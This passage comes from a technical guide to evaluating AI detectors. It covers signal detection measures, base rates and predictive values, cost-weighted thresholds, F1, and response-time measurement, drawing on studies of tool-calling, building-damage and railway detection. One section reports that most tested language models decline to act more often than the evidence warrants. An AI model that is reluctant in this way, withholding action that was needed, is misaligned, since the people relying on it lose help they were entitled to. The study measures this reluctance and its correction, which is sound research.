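A′ = 0.5 + (H − FA)(1 + H − FA) / [4H(1 − FA)]

A′ is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, and the example AI gets 0.96. However, A′ also depends on the threshold. If the example AI's scores are normal with equal spreads, its A′ falls to 0.92 at the strict threshold of c = 1. Stanislaw and Todorov report that some specialists argue against using A′ at all, while one suggests that it may work better than d′ when the scores are normal but their spreads differ. They generally prefer an ROC area estimated from ratings when one is available.

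Son and Bolton (2025), in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, use A′ to score an AI's explanations for its film recommendations. A hit is a feature that the explanation mentions and the film has. Their formula adds to 0.5 even when the false-alarm rate exceeds the hit rate, whereas Stanislaw and Todorov subtract from 0.5 in that case. An AI that got nearly everything backwards, with a 5% hit rate and a 90% false-alarm rate, would therefore score 0.96 with Son and Bolton's formula and 0.04 with Stanislaw and Todorov's.

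A more practical problem with d′ and c is that z is infinite when a rate is 0 or 1. One correction, called the loglinear approach, adds one half to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and adds one to the number of cases of each kind:

H = (hits + ½) / (targets + 1)

FA = (false alarms + ½) / (non-targets + 1)

Stanislaw and Todorov report that advocates of the loglinear correction recommend applying it every time, even when neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate is 0 or 1. They describe a different correction as the most common, one that only replaces rates of 0 with ½ ÷ n and rates of 1 with (n − ½) ÷ n, where n is the number of targets for the hit rate and the number of non-targets for the false-alarm rate. With either correction, d′ depends partly on the size of the test. For an AI with a false-alarm rate of 5%, d′ is about 3.6 if it finds all 20 targets in a small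 test and about 4.2 if it finds all 100 in a larger one.

### When language models decide to act

An AI agent that can use tools has to decide whether a situation calls for action. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a detection problem, in which acting when action is needed is a hit and acting when it is not is a false alarm. On an existing test of when to call a software tool, the models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and correct-rejection rate), 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. On this test, gemma-2-9b needs a looser threshold and Phi-3.5-mini a stricter one.

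To study thresholds more carefully, Dong and colleagues built FlipAct, a set of 1,880 yes-or-no questions about whether using a certain tool would be wise. One group of four questions covers using a humidifier or an industrial dehumidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. A model needs the same knowledge about the humidifier in both rooms, but the right answer depends on the room. A rule computes each answer and an evidence score from −3 to +3 for how much closer the tool would bring the room to normal. The very dry room is two steps from normal and the humidifier adds two steps of moisture, so it scores +2. The dehumidifier would leave that room five steps from normal, three further than before, so it scores −3.

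For each of 44 open models, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers at each evidence score. The steepness of the curve measures discrimination, and the score at which it crosses 50% measures the threshold. Discrimination generally rose with size within a model family. For Qwen3, for example, the steepness rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. Size did not determine the threshold. Two releases of Mistral-Small, each with 24 billion parameters, had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10. With reasoning switched off, the researchers could estimate the thresholds of 21 models well, and 18 of these models answered "yes" less often than the rule warranted.

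A strict threshold on a yes-or-no test can partly reflect a tendency to answer "no" regardless of the question. Dong and colleagues checked for this in 16 models by also asking reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. Four models mostly answered "no" to both versions, so their apparent caution was largely a bias toward that word. The other 12 still tended to decide against acting.

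They then tried to change the threshold without changing discrimination. In one experiment, they added a pattern to the model's internal activity while it ran, a technique called steering. On the tool-calling test, steering made a Mistral model call the tool in 55% of cases, up from 37%, and moved c from 0.39 to −0.13. Its accuracy fell by about three points. But they had chosen the steering strength from settings that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that steering leaves discrimination unchanged.

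Better evidence comes from four models trained to imitate their own steered versions. On questions held out of training, the models became more willing to act, and none showed a significant change in discrimination, although the data could not rule out a modest change for two of them. Accuracy rose by one to five points because all four had started out too reluctant to act. On other tests, the area under the ROC curve stayed within 0.02 of its previous value. Training on the correct answers, rather than by imitation, raised discrimination and improved accuracy on FlipAct by 17 to 24 points, but the gain in discrimination did not carry over to the other tests.

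FlipAct's thresholds are less useful than its discrimination scores as general descriptions of a model. The discrimination scores agreed fairly well with d′ on three of four outside tests, with correlations of about 0.7. The thresholds had almost no relation to c on two of the tests and no reliable relation on any, so a team would need to measure the threshold on its own task. The exact values should also be treated with caution because the models responded mostly to whether the evidence was favourable and little to how strong it was. In 9 of the 21 models, the share of "yes" answers never reached 50%, so the fitted curve crosses that level only by extrapolation. Dong and colleagues therefore use the thresholds only to rank models and to tell strict models from loose ones.

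### When a looser threshold looks like better detection

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, studied an AI that inspects photographs of buildings after an earthquake and labels each one green, yellow or red, where red means unsafe. Of the 65 buildings in the test, 37 were unsafe. The AI labelled 10 of these red, a hit rate of 27%, and none of the other 28. Its d′ was 1.52 and its c was 1.35, so it had some ability to recognise unsafe buildings but a very strict threshold. When Zhou gave it the published descriptions of the damage instead of its own, d′ rose to 2.42 and c fell to 0.91, which is still a strict threshold.

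Zhou tried two ways to make the AI report more buildings as unsafe ("red"). The first was to lower the probability the same model needed to assign a red label. The second was to steer the model with a pattern Zhou had found by comparing its activity on frightening and neutral photographs, none of which showed damaged buildings. Each method produced 38 red labels. The accuracy and F1 in this table are calculated from the counts, treating green and yellow as one category.

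| | Hits (of 37) | False alarms (of 28) | Accuracy | F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI | 10 | 0 | 58% | 0.43 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Lower cut-off | 25 | 13 | 62% | 0.67 | 0.53 | −0.18 |
| Steering | 28 | 10 | 71% | 0.75 | 1.03 | −0.16 |

Recall (the hit rate), accuracy and F1 all rose in both cases, while d′ fell. Someone who saw only the first three would probably conclude that the AI had become better at recognising damage. Accuracy rose because more than half of the test buildings were unsafe, so the extra hits outnumbered the extra false alarms. If only one building in ten were unsafe, the steered AI would have an accuracy of about 65% at the same hit and false-alarm rates, compared with 93% for the original.

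The pattern used for steering seems to matter. A random pattern of the same strength raised the hit rate by only 5 percentage points, and one associated with happiness raised it by 3. Subtracting the fear pattern stopped the AI from labelling any building red. Steering the AI only while it described the photographs produced 94% of the increase in hits, whereas steering it only when it later chose a label had almost no effect. So although c describes a threshold, it can be changed without changing the step where the system makes its final decision.

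Zhou argues that steering is better than lowering the cut-off because it reduces discrimination less. The steered AI did have three more hits and three fewer false alarms with the same number of red labels. But lowering the cut-off does not change the scores, so it cannot make them worse at separating safe from unsafe buildings. The drop in d′ from 1.52 to 0.53 suggests that the assumptions behind d′ do not fit these scores, or that 65 buildings are too few to estimate it well.

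The original d′ of 1.52 depends heavily on the correction for a false-alarm rate of zero. If the AI had wrongly labelled one of the 28 other buildings red, the same formula would have given about 1.03, the same as after steering. There is therefore good evidence that steering made the AI report danger much more readily, but only weak evidence on whether its discrimination changed. Zhou could test this better by comparing the areas under the ROC curve before and after steering on a larger set of buildings, because the area doesn't require the correction or equal spreads.

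## How rare events and unequal costs change what the rates mean

The example AI finds 90% of targets and raises an alarm on 5% of harmless cases. A person who receives an alarm needs to know the chance that it is true, which depends on the base rate as well as on these two rates. The best alarm threshold also depends on the base rate, and on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

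### From the AI's rates to predictive values

In the running example, 90 of the 585 alarms are true, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 15%. Of the 9,415 silences, 9,405 are correct, so the negative predictive value (NPV) is 99.9%. As Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, both values follow by Bayes' theorem from the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate. With H for the hit rate, FA for the false-alarm rate and p for the base rate, the formulas are:

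PPV = Hp / [Hp + FA(1 − p)]

NPV = (1 − FA)(1 − p) / [(1 − FA)(1 − p) + (1 − H)p]

In the first formula, Hp is the share of all cases that are hits (0.9%) and FA(1 − p) is the share that are false alarms (4.95%). The PPV is therefore 0.9/5.85, or 15%.

The same calculation is easier to do in odds. Before the AI looks at a case, the odds that it contains a target are 1 to 99. A target is 18 times as likely to set off an alarm as a harmless case is (90% against 5%), so after an alarm the odds are 18 to 99, which is again a probability of 15%. For half the alarms to be true, a target would have to be 99 times as likely to set one off as a harmless case is, so at the same hit rate the AI would have to cut its false alarms from 495 to 90.

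The NPV of 99.9% is high mainly because targets are rare. Because 99% of cases here contain no target, even a detector that never raises an alarm would have an NPV of 99%. When the AI raises no alarm, the chance of a target still falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) described this problem in cars. Engineers had developed alarms with high hit rates and low false-alarm rates, but real collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms would precede one. Experience with other technologies also suggested that drivers would dislike false warnings. Suppose a collision alarm has a hit rate of 99.9% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and that one in 10,000 encounters with another vehicle is truly dangerous. In 10,000 encounters, the alarm will give about one true warning and ten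 false ones.

When targets become rarer and the threshold stays fixed, a larger share of alarms is false. The false-alarm rate as defined here does not change, because its denominator contains only harmless cases. Writers on alarms sometimes describe this effect in a confusing way. Wickens and Colcombe, for example, warn that a low base rate will "further escalate the false alarm rate" if designers also want few misses.

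### Why scores from a balanced test do not carry over

Developers often test an AI on a set with a much higher proportion of targets than there will be in use, partly because a hit rate measured on only a few targets is uncertain. This table shows the results the example AI would produce on 10,000 cases at four base rates if its hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same.

| Base rate | Hits | False alarms | PPV | NPV |
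|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 81.8% | 97.4% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 94.7% | 90.5% |

At a base rate of 20%, four alarms in five are true. If a hospital bought the AI because of that figure and used it for screening, where 1% of patients have the disease, more than four alarms in five would be false, even though the AI itself had not changed.

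Laboratory studies of alerts have the same limitation. Wiczorek and her colleagues asked 60 students to search blurred grids of digits for the number 3, with help from a cue that was red to signal a 3 and green to signal none. Half of the grids contained a 3. In one version, 90% of the red cues and 75% of the green cues were correct, which implies a hit rate of about 69% and a false-alarm rate of about 8%. If only 1% of the grids had contained a 3, the same hit and false-alarm rates would have made 8% of the red cues and 99.7% of the green cues correct. People's responses to a red cue that is right 90% of the time may therefore be a poor guide to their responses in screening.

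An evaluator can avoid this mistake by calculating the predictive values from the test's hit rate and false-alarm rate and the base rate expected in use. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, describe both rates as stable properties of a detector, provided that the targets and non-targets stay the same. These can easily differ between testing and use. A balanced test set may contain large tumours and healthy scans, while scans in a clinic show small tumours or harmless oddities, and then both rates will change.

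The expected base rate is often uncertain too. If it could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, the example AI's PPV could be from 8% to 27%, even if the developers have measured its hit and false alarm rates precisely.

### The threshold with the highest expected value

A team can choose an alarm threshold by putting a value on each of the four outcomes. Suppose the AI has given a case a certain score. If the target is present, an alarm turns a miss into a hit, which gains the value of the hit and avoids the cost of the miss. If the target is absent, the alarm turns a correct rejection into a false alarm, which gives up the value of the correct rejection and adds the cost of the false alarm. The alarm is worth raising when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

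P(present | score) × (value of a hit + cost of a miss) > P(absent | score) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm)

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the target is present at a given score are the base-rate odds multiplied by β. Here β is the height of the target curve at that score divided by the height of the non-target curve. Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest β at which an alarm is worthwhile:

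β* = [P(absent) / P(present)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

A high β* means the threshold should be strict. The first bracket raises β* when targets are rare, and the second lowers it when misses have serious consequences.

To calculate hit and false-alarm rates from β*, an evaluator needs the corresponding c, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* gives the best c when the only goal is to maximise the number of correct answers. It is c = ln(P(absent)/P(present))/d′, where d′ is the distance between the curves. With costs included, the formula becomes c = ln(β*)/d′. This formula assumes normal curves with equal spreads.

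If both kinds of error are equally costly and both kinds of correct answer are equally valuable, the second bracket is 1 and β* is 99. For the example AI, c is then ln(99)/2.93, or 1.57, a very strict criterion. The AI would make about 46 hits and 12 false alarms. It would miss more than half the targets, but its total number of errors would fall from 505 to 66.

Few hospitals would accept that. If a miss instead costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, and correct answers have no value beyond avoiding those costs, β* is 99/50, or about 2, close to the AI's present setting of 1.7. At the best threshold, the AI would produce about 89 hits and 444 false alarms. The present setting would be best if a miss cost about 58 times as much as a false alarm.

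The next table gives the total cost of the errors at several thresholds, counting one false alarm as one unit.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 100 | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| β = 99 | 54 | 12 | 66 | 2,712 |
| β = 2 | 11 | 444 | 455 | 994 |
| β = 1.7 (as tested) | 10 | 495 | 505 | 995 |
| Loose (c = −1) | 1 | 3,184 | 3,185 | 3,234 |

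A rough estimate of the cost of a missed tumour is usually enough, because the total cost changes slowly near the best threshold. If a team assumed that a miss was 25 times as costly as a false alarm when it was really 50 times as costly, it would choose a threshold with about 84 hits and 263 false alarms, and its total cost would be about 7% above the minimum. Treating the two errors as equally costly would make the total cost 2.7 times the minimum.

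The calculation is less reliable at extreme thresholds. The 12 false alarms at β = 99 depend on the far tail of the non-target curve, three standard deviations from its mean. A test at a false-alarm rate of 5% gives almost no information about that tail, so a team considering such a strict threshold should count the false alarms at that threshold directly.

The formula also treats each alarm as the final decision. When a person checks the alarms, a false alarm may waste only a few minutes, unless the person also gets it wrong and orders an unnecessary operation. The costs in the formula should therefore reflect what happens after the person has dealt with the alarm. Sorkin and Woods used a model to show that the threshold that is best for the AI alone may not be best for the team.

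The same formula applies when a person checks an AI's work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, still being designed, of how well people work with an AI assistant. In one kind of question, the candidate corrects an AI's draft that contains planted errors. Correcting an error is a hit, and changing a true statement is a false alarm. If the test counted only hits, a candidate could get full marks by changing every sentence. The test therefore includes surprising but true statements, and candidates must both correct the errors and leave the correct content alone to pass.

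Peh and colleagues describe over-reliance on the AI as a criterion that is "too lenient for the stakes". The criterion is lenient towards the AI's draft, but by their own formula for c it is strict, because someone who over-relies on the AI rarely reports an error.

### Whether people choose good thresholds

Many alarms let the user adjust the threshold. Botzer and colleagues tested how well people do this in two experiments with engineering students, 72 in the first and 57 in the second. The students ran a simulated production line on which a red or green cue marked each product as faulty or intact. They knew how common faults were and how many points they would lose for each error, and they could reset the cue's threshold after every ten products. One group had only this information. A second group also saw the hit and false-alarm rates that each threshold would produce, and a third saw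 the predictive values instead.

The students who saw predictive values lost the fewest points. In the first experiment, they lost an average of 8.7 points per product, compared with 9.9 for those who saw the hit and false-alarm rates and 11.8 for those who saw neither. Only the difference between 8.7 and 11.8 was statistically significant. In the second experiment, each kind of information was significantly better than none.

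All three groups gave too little weight to the penalties for errors. In the first experiment, one type of error lost 120 points and the other lost 50. Swapping these penalties should have moved the threshold by 1.7 units of ln β, but the students moved it by less than 0.5.

The second experiment compared costs and base rates more directly. From the same starting point, the researchers either raised the share of faulty products from 30% to 85% or made misses much more expensive than false alarms. They chose the numbers so that either change gave the same best threshold, an ln β of −0.86. When faults became more common, the students who saw predictive values moved their average setting too far, from 1.3 to −1.61. When misses became more expensive, they moved it only to 0.39.

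Many students said they had aimed for about 95% on one of the percentages they were shown and about 85% on the other, and their settings fit this account quite well. This habit is reasonable when faults make up 15% to 85% of products, as they did here, but it could do a lot of harm when targets are rare. For about 80% of the example AI's alarms to be true, its threshold would have to be near β = 99, where it misses 54 of the 100 targets. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, five in six alarms are false at the best threshold.

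The participants had all taken statistics courses, and Botzer and colleagues suggest that the familiar 5% significance criterion may have made 95% attractive to them. Other users might aim for different figures. Showing users predictive values seems to be only a partial solution, since it helped these students respond to the base rate but not to the costs.

### What F1 assumes about costs

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the PPV) and recall (the hit rate):

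F1 = 2 × PPV × H / (PPV + H) = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

The example AI's F1 is 180/685, or 0.26. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. The ordinary average of the AI's 15% precision and 90% recall would be 53%. If either precision or recall is zero, F1 is also zero. *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (2020) mentions this property and reports that some researchers doubt whether it makes sense to combine two such different quantities.

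The F1 formula does not include correct rejections. Suppose the example AI had made the same 90 hits, 10 misses and 495 false alarms in 100,000 cases instead of 10,000. Its false-alarm rate would be 0.5% instead of 5%, a large improvement in discrimination, but its F1 would still be 0.26.

Powers objected to this in 2011 and went further in *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015), calling the score "based on a mistake" and unsuitable in most contexts. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) replies that whether a measure should ignore the negative cases depends on the aims of the study. This seems right. The extra correct rejections make no difference to a person who reads only the alarms, who has the same work and finds the same targets in both versions of the example, but they matter a great deal to a researcher comparing how well two systems tell targets from non-targets.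 And when nobody can count the correct rejections, as with polyps on a bowel wall, a score that leaves them out is convenient.

F1 also implicitly weights misses against false alarms. The weights are equal only if the number of hits is fixed, when one more miss lowers F1 exactly as much as one more false alarm. Changing the threshold changes the number of hits too. The denominator of F1, 2 × hits + misses + false alarms, equals the number of targets plus the number of alarms (100 + 585). If the AI raises one more alarm, with probability q of being true, the numerator grows by 2q on average and the denominator by 1. F1 therefore goes up when q is greater than half of F1.

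The example AI gets its best F1, about 0.61, at a strict threshold with 57 hits and 29 false alarms. The least convincing of those 86 alarms has a 31% chance of being true, which is half of 0.61. Raising an alarm at 31% and no lower makes sense if a miss is 69/31, or about 2.2, times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 20%, the same AI's best F1 would be about 0.86, and the same reasoning gives a ratio of 1.3. A developer who tunes the threshold to maximise F1 therefore accepts a weighting of misses against false alarms that depends on the test set, probably without knowing it.

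If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the strict setting, which has the best F1, has a total cost of 43 × 50 + 29, or 2,179, more than twice that of the present setting. Powers notes that the general form of F1 can weight precision and recall differently. One common version, F2, counts a miss as heavily as four false alarms when the number of hits is fixed. F2 still scores the strict setting higher than the present one, 0.59 against 0.46.

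F1 scores from test sets with different base rates are not comparable either. The example AI's F1 rises from 0.26 at a base rate of 1% to 0.92 on a balanced set, even though its hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. A team that can estimate its costs even roughly will learn more from the total cost of errors at its own base rate than from F1.

### When some misses are worse than others

So far, every miss has counted equally. But for an automatic train driver, missing a person on the track just ahead is much worse than missing one on a distant platform. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) studied whether people take this difference into account when they judge an AI.

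Müller ran three experiments at the Dresden University of Technology, each with 33 new participants. They saw 48 sequences of ten still images showing people near railway tracks, with a red highlight on each person the AI had supposedly detected. Müller had placed the highlights by hand to control the mistakes. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100 and explained each rating in writing. They had learned from an instruction video that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger.

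In the first experiment, sequences without mistakes got an average rating of 95. The rating fell to 66 when the AI missed people who were hard to see, and to 54 when it missed people in plain sight. But the position of the missed person made the biggest difference. This table gives the average ratings in all three experiments for sequences where the AI missed hard-to-see people.

| Position of the missed person | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
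|---|---|---|---|
| In the train's path, under 40 m away | 36 | 38 | 45 |
| In the path, 40 to 80 m | 57 | 53 | 60 |
| In the path, over 80 m | 62 | 57 | 68 |
| Clear of the path, under 40 m | 69 | 69 | 75 |
| Clear of the path, 40 to 80 m | 77 | 78 | 82 |
| Clear of the path, over 80 m | 82 | 80 | 85 |

Distance affects visibility as well as danger, so participants might have rated the AI more harshly for missing nearby people because they were easier to see. The results for people in plain sight suggest that danger mattered too. When the AI missed someone in plain sight, the average rating was about 45 if the person was in the train's path and about 65 if they were clear of it, and distance made no significant difference.

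The second experiment added false alarms, such as a highlight on a safety vest or a poster. Participants rated these 79 on average, compared with 65 for misses. Most of that gap came from position, because many of the missed people were in the train's path, while only two of the 48 sequences had a falsely highlighted object there. When Müller compared just the mistakes outside the path, participants rated misses lower than false alarms only within 40 metres of the train (69 against 78).

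In the third experiment, adding a false alarm to a sequence with a miss lowered the average rating from 72 to 65. In the second experiment, a false alarm on its own had lowered the rating by 16 points compared with a perfect performance, so participants did not simply add up the penalties for each mistake.

Their ratings also did not match an image-by-image count of misses. Missing a person in only two of the ten images lowered the AI's rating less than missing them in three or more, but from three images up, the number made no significant difference. In the first experiment, the average rating was 56 when the AI missed someone in three images and 58 when it missed them in all ten.

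The participants knew that the AI only had to detect people, but Müller's main interpretation is that they seem to have rated it partly on whether it would help avoid collisions. This is a problem for a safety audit of the detector, because two detectors that miss the same number of people could get very different ratings depending on where those people were standing. Engineers might then try to fix a component that had done what they built it to do.

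The results can also be read as an argument against plain counts. The railway wants to avoid hitting people, but a hit rate gives the same weight to a person lying on the track as to one standing safely behind a fence. The participants' ratings reflected how serious each miss was, which the hit rate leaves out. On this view, the participants answered a more useful question than the one Müller asked.

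The ratings would be a poor measure of gravity, though. The participants were laypeople, and Müller expects that railway and AI experts would have judged differently. There were only 48 sequences, and some features occurred together. For example, sequences with large groups tended to show people in danger, which may explain why ratings fell again when eight or more people were present. Participants also rated any performance without mistakes at the top of the scale, so the AI got no extra credit for finding people who were especially hard to see or in particular danger.

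An evaluator can count hits and misses separately for people in the train's path and people clear of it, which keeps the detector's task separate from how serious its mistakes are. The AI doesn't have to judge danger, because the evaluator can mark the path on the test images. If the team needs one number, it can weight each kind of miss by how serious it is.

Suppose detector A misses 2 people in the path and 8 clear of it, while detector B misses 1 in the path and 30 clear of it. Detector A has fewer misses, 10 against 31. But if a miss in the path counts 50 times as much as one clear of it, B is better, with a weighted total of 80 against 108. B is better only when that ratio is above 22, so the team should agree on the ratio before it sees the results.

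## Measuring response time together with accuracy

Weighting misses by seriousness still counts all hits equally, including those that come too late to help. An evaluator who wants to count late hits as failures has to decide what to time, measure it, and set a limit.

### Where each clock starts and stops

People use "response time" for at least five different intervals. Suppose an intruder enters a company's network, and 20 seconds later the AI that monitors it receives the relevant log. The AI starts writing an alarm at 22 seconds and finishes it at 30. A security analyst opens the alarm at 130 seconds, studies the evidence and decides at 250 seconds to disconnect the machine. Otherwise, the intruder would have started copying files at 310 seconds.

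| Interval | Clock starts | Clock stops | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI processing time | The AI receives the case | The AI finishes its answer | 10 s |
| Time to first output | The AI receives the case | The first part of the answer appears | 2 s |
| Warning time left | The AI finishes its alarm | The harm begins | 280 s |
| Person's reaction time | The AI finishes its alarm | The person opens it | 100 s |
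| Time to final team decision | The AI receives the case | The person decides | 230 s |

Doubling the AI's speed would bring the decision forward by 5 seconds, while having the analyst open the alarm immediately would bring it forward by 100 seconds. The five intervals exclude the 20 seconds before the log reached the AI, although that delay also reduces the warning time.

Starting the clock at a different moment can reverse a result. In *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026), language models decided whether to accept or reject samples in a simulated laboratory, and the system rejected a sample if the answer came late. The study compared a fast mode of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, which answers directly, with a thinking mode, which can reason first. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds from the moment the system sent the request, 98.8% of the fast answers and 54.5% of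 the thinking answers were on time. In a separate run, the clock started when the measurement became available, and at least 96.5% of the answers in each mode were late. Preparing the requests and spacing them out had taken a median of 4.6 seconds. The experimenters chose the spacing, but a real laboratory would also have to count any delay before the request goes out.

The end of the interval needs the same care, because chatbots usually display an answer while they are still producing it. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, therefore define time to first token as the time from when the user submits a prompt to when the first word or piece of a word appears. Their system then displayed 25 tokens a second, so a 300-token answer took another 12 seconds to finish. For an alarm, the time to first output matters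 only if the person can act on the first few words. For spoken conversation, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, ended the interval when a virtual character began its real answer, not when it said a filler such as "hmm, let's see".

### Medians and slow tails

Suppose one AI answers 95 of 100 cases in 2 seconds each and the other 5 in 60 seconds each, while a second AI takes 4.9 seconds on every case. Both have a mean response time of 4.9 seconds. With a 10-second deadline, the first AI is late on 5% of cases and the second is never late. With a 3-second deadline, the first is still late on 5% of cases, but the second is late on all of them. Although their means are equal, the two AIs differ in median response time (2 seconds against 4.9) and 99th percentile (60 seconds against 4.9).

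Haiku's response times have a long tail of slow answers. In the runs timed from the request, its thinking mode had a median of 2.06 seconds and a 99th percentile of 6.99 seconds, so about one answer in a hundred took more than three times as long as the median.

If evaluators drop the attempts that never finish, an AI that often hangs will look faster than it is. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring AI agents on reasoning tasks, keeps failed and timed-out attempts and reports the mean, the median and the 90th percentile.

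An evaluator who averages only the times of the 90 hits in the running example also leaves out the missed targets. The evaluator can instead treat the time to find a missed target as infinite. This makes the mean infinite, but the median is still the time by which the AI had found half of all the targets. The 95th percentile is also infinite, because the AI missed one target in ten.

### Trading speed for accuracy

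People make more mistakes when they hurry, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. The most widely used account of it is the drift-diffusion model (Vandierendonck, 2021, *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures*). In this model, evidence builds up noisily between two boundaries, one for each possible answer, and the person answers when it reaches either one. If the boundaries are far apart, noise is less likely to carry the evidence to the wrong one, but the answer takes longer.

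In the simplest version of the model, the average time spent deciding is proportional to (2P − 1) × ln[P/(1 − P)], where P is the proportion of correct answers. If the quality of the evidence stays the same, raising accuracy from 85% to 95% therefore makes the average decision take about 2.2 times as long. The distance between the boundaries measures caution, which is separate from the quality of the evidence, much as the alarm threshold is separate from discrimination.

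Many language models can also spend more time on a question by writing out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested commercial models on eye charts. xAI's Grok scored 64.1% in its fast mode, with a median time of 8 seconds, and 96.6% in its thinking mode, with a median of 85 seconds. OpenAI's GPT was slower and less accurate in its thinking mode, scoring 93.3% in 104 seconds, compared with 97.0% in 70 seconds without it. Operators timed the trials with a stopwatch, so these times include how long they spent handling the system.

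Extra time can also leave accuracy almost unchanged. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a set of 50 radiology cases, GPT-5 was right on 25% of cases at low reasoning effort, 25% at medium and 26% at high. Its mean response time rose from 10.5 to 28.8 and then to 65.6 seconds. A team using high effort would have waited about six times as long as one using low effort, for about one more correct answer per 100 cases.

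One possible reason is that the model missed visual evidence it needed for its reasoning. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) found that accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning, but that extra reasoning helped mainly when the model could already extract the visual evidence reliably. This might explain the radiology result, but it fits the eye charts less well, because reading them is largely a visual task and Grok still gained more than 30 points.

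Even for a single model, a small amount of reasoning may provide most of the benefit. When Barazandeh and colleagues did not account for deadlines, low-effort thinking cut Haiku's average loss from poor decisions by 79% compared with the fast mode. They detected no further gain at medium or high effort, although the 99th percentile of response time rose from 8.6 seconds at low effort to 14.2 seconds at high effort. Teams should therefore test each effort setting on their own cases.

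### How a deadline turns late hits into misses

When a task has a deadline, the evaluator counts an alarm on a real target as a hit only if it arrives in time. A late alarm counts as a miss.

| Deadline | Careful AI's hit rate | Quick AI's hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 10% | 60% |
| 5 s | 40% | 75% |
| 10 s | 70% | 75% |
| 20 s | 84% | 75% |
| 60 s | 90% | 75% |
| None | 90% | 75% |

To plot the whole curve, the evaluator puts the deadline on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis, sorts the hits by response time, and raises the curve by 1/100 at each hit. The curve levels off at the hit rate the AI would have without a deadline. Here the two curves cross between 10 and 20 seconds, so the quick AI is better for a team that has to act within 10 seconds, and the careful AI is better for a team that can wait 20. Each AI also needs a curve for false alarms, because otherwise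 an AI could do well by immediately raising an alarm on everything.

*AlphaDiana* applies the same method to overall accuracy. It scores one set of attempts under 17 time limits and counts a correct answer as a failure if it comes after the limit. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and test, some shorter limit kept at least 99% of the original accuracy.

This method assumes that the AI would give the same answers if it knew about the shorter deadline. People adapt to deadlines, and Dambacher and Hubner warn in *Investigating the speed-accuracy trade-off* that a known deadline and an unpredictable signal to answer may not measure the same process. Barazandeh and colleagues tested the assumption with Haiku's thinking mode and a larger Claude model, Opus 5.5. Telling the models the real deadline changed the value of their on-time answers by at most 0.02, on a scale where accepting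 a good sample earns 1, though the true change could be as large as about 0.05.

The effect of a late answer depends on what the system does when no answer arrives in time. Suppose the AI in the running example is late on one case in five, whether or not the case contains a target. If the system stays silent on those cases, there are 72 hits and 396 false alarms. If it raises an alarm on all of them, as a cautious railway might by stopping the train, the same answers from the AI result in 92 hits and 2,376 false alarms.

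Multiplying an AI's accuracy by the share of its answers that arrive on time can be badly misleading, because difficult cases often take longer. In one simulated laboratory decision, the evidence showed that a sample was almost certainly good. The fast mode wrongly rejected it in 0.9 seconds. The thinking mode correctly accepted it, but took 3.7 seconds. The deadline was 2.1 seconds, so the system had already rejected the sample.

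Barazandeh and colleagues replayed 1,200 decisions against a 2.1-second deadline. About 45% of Haiku's thinking answers were on time, and the average thinking answer, on time or late, was worth 0.16 more than rejecting the sample. Multiplying these figures predicts a gain of about 0.073 per decision. The real gain was 0.023, because the on-time answers were worth an average of 0.05 more than rejecting, compared with 0.25 for the late ones. Comparing only similar decisions lowered the prediction to 0.047, still twice the real gain. A repeat with 300 new decisions confirmed that late answers were worth more, but not that the fast mode was better overall. The decisions were synthetic. In a separate test, the deadline had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose fast mode was already good.

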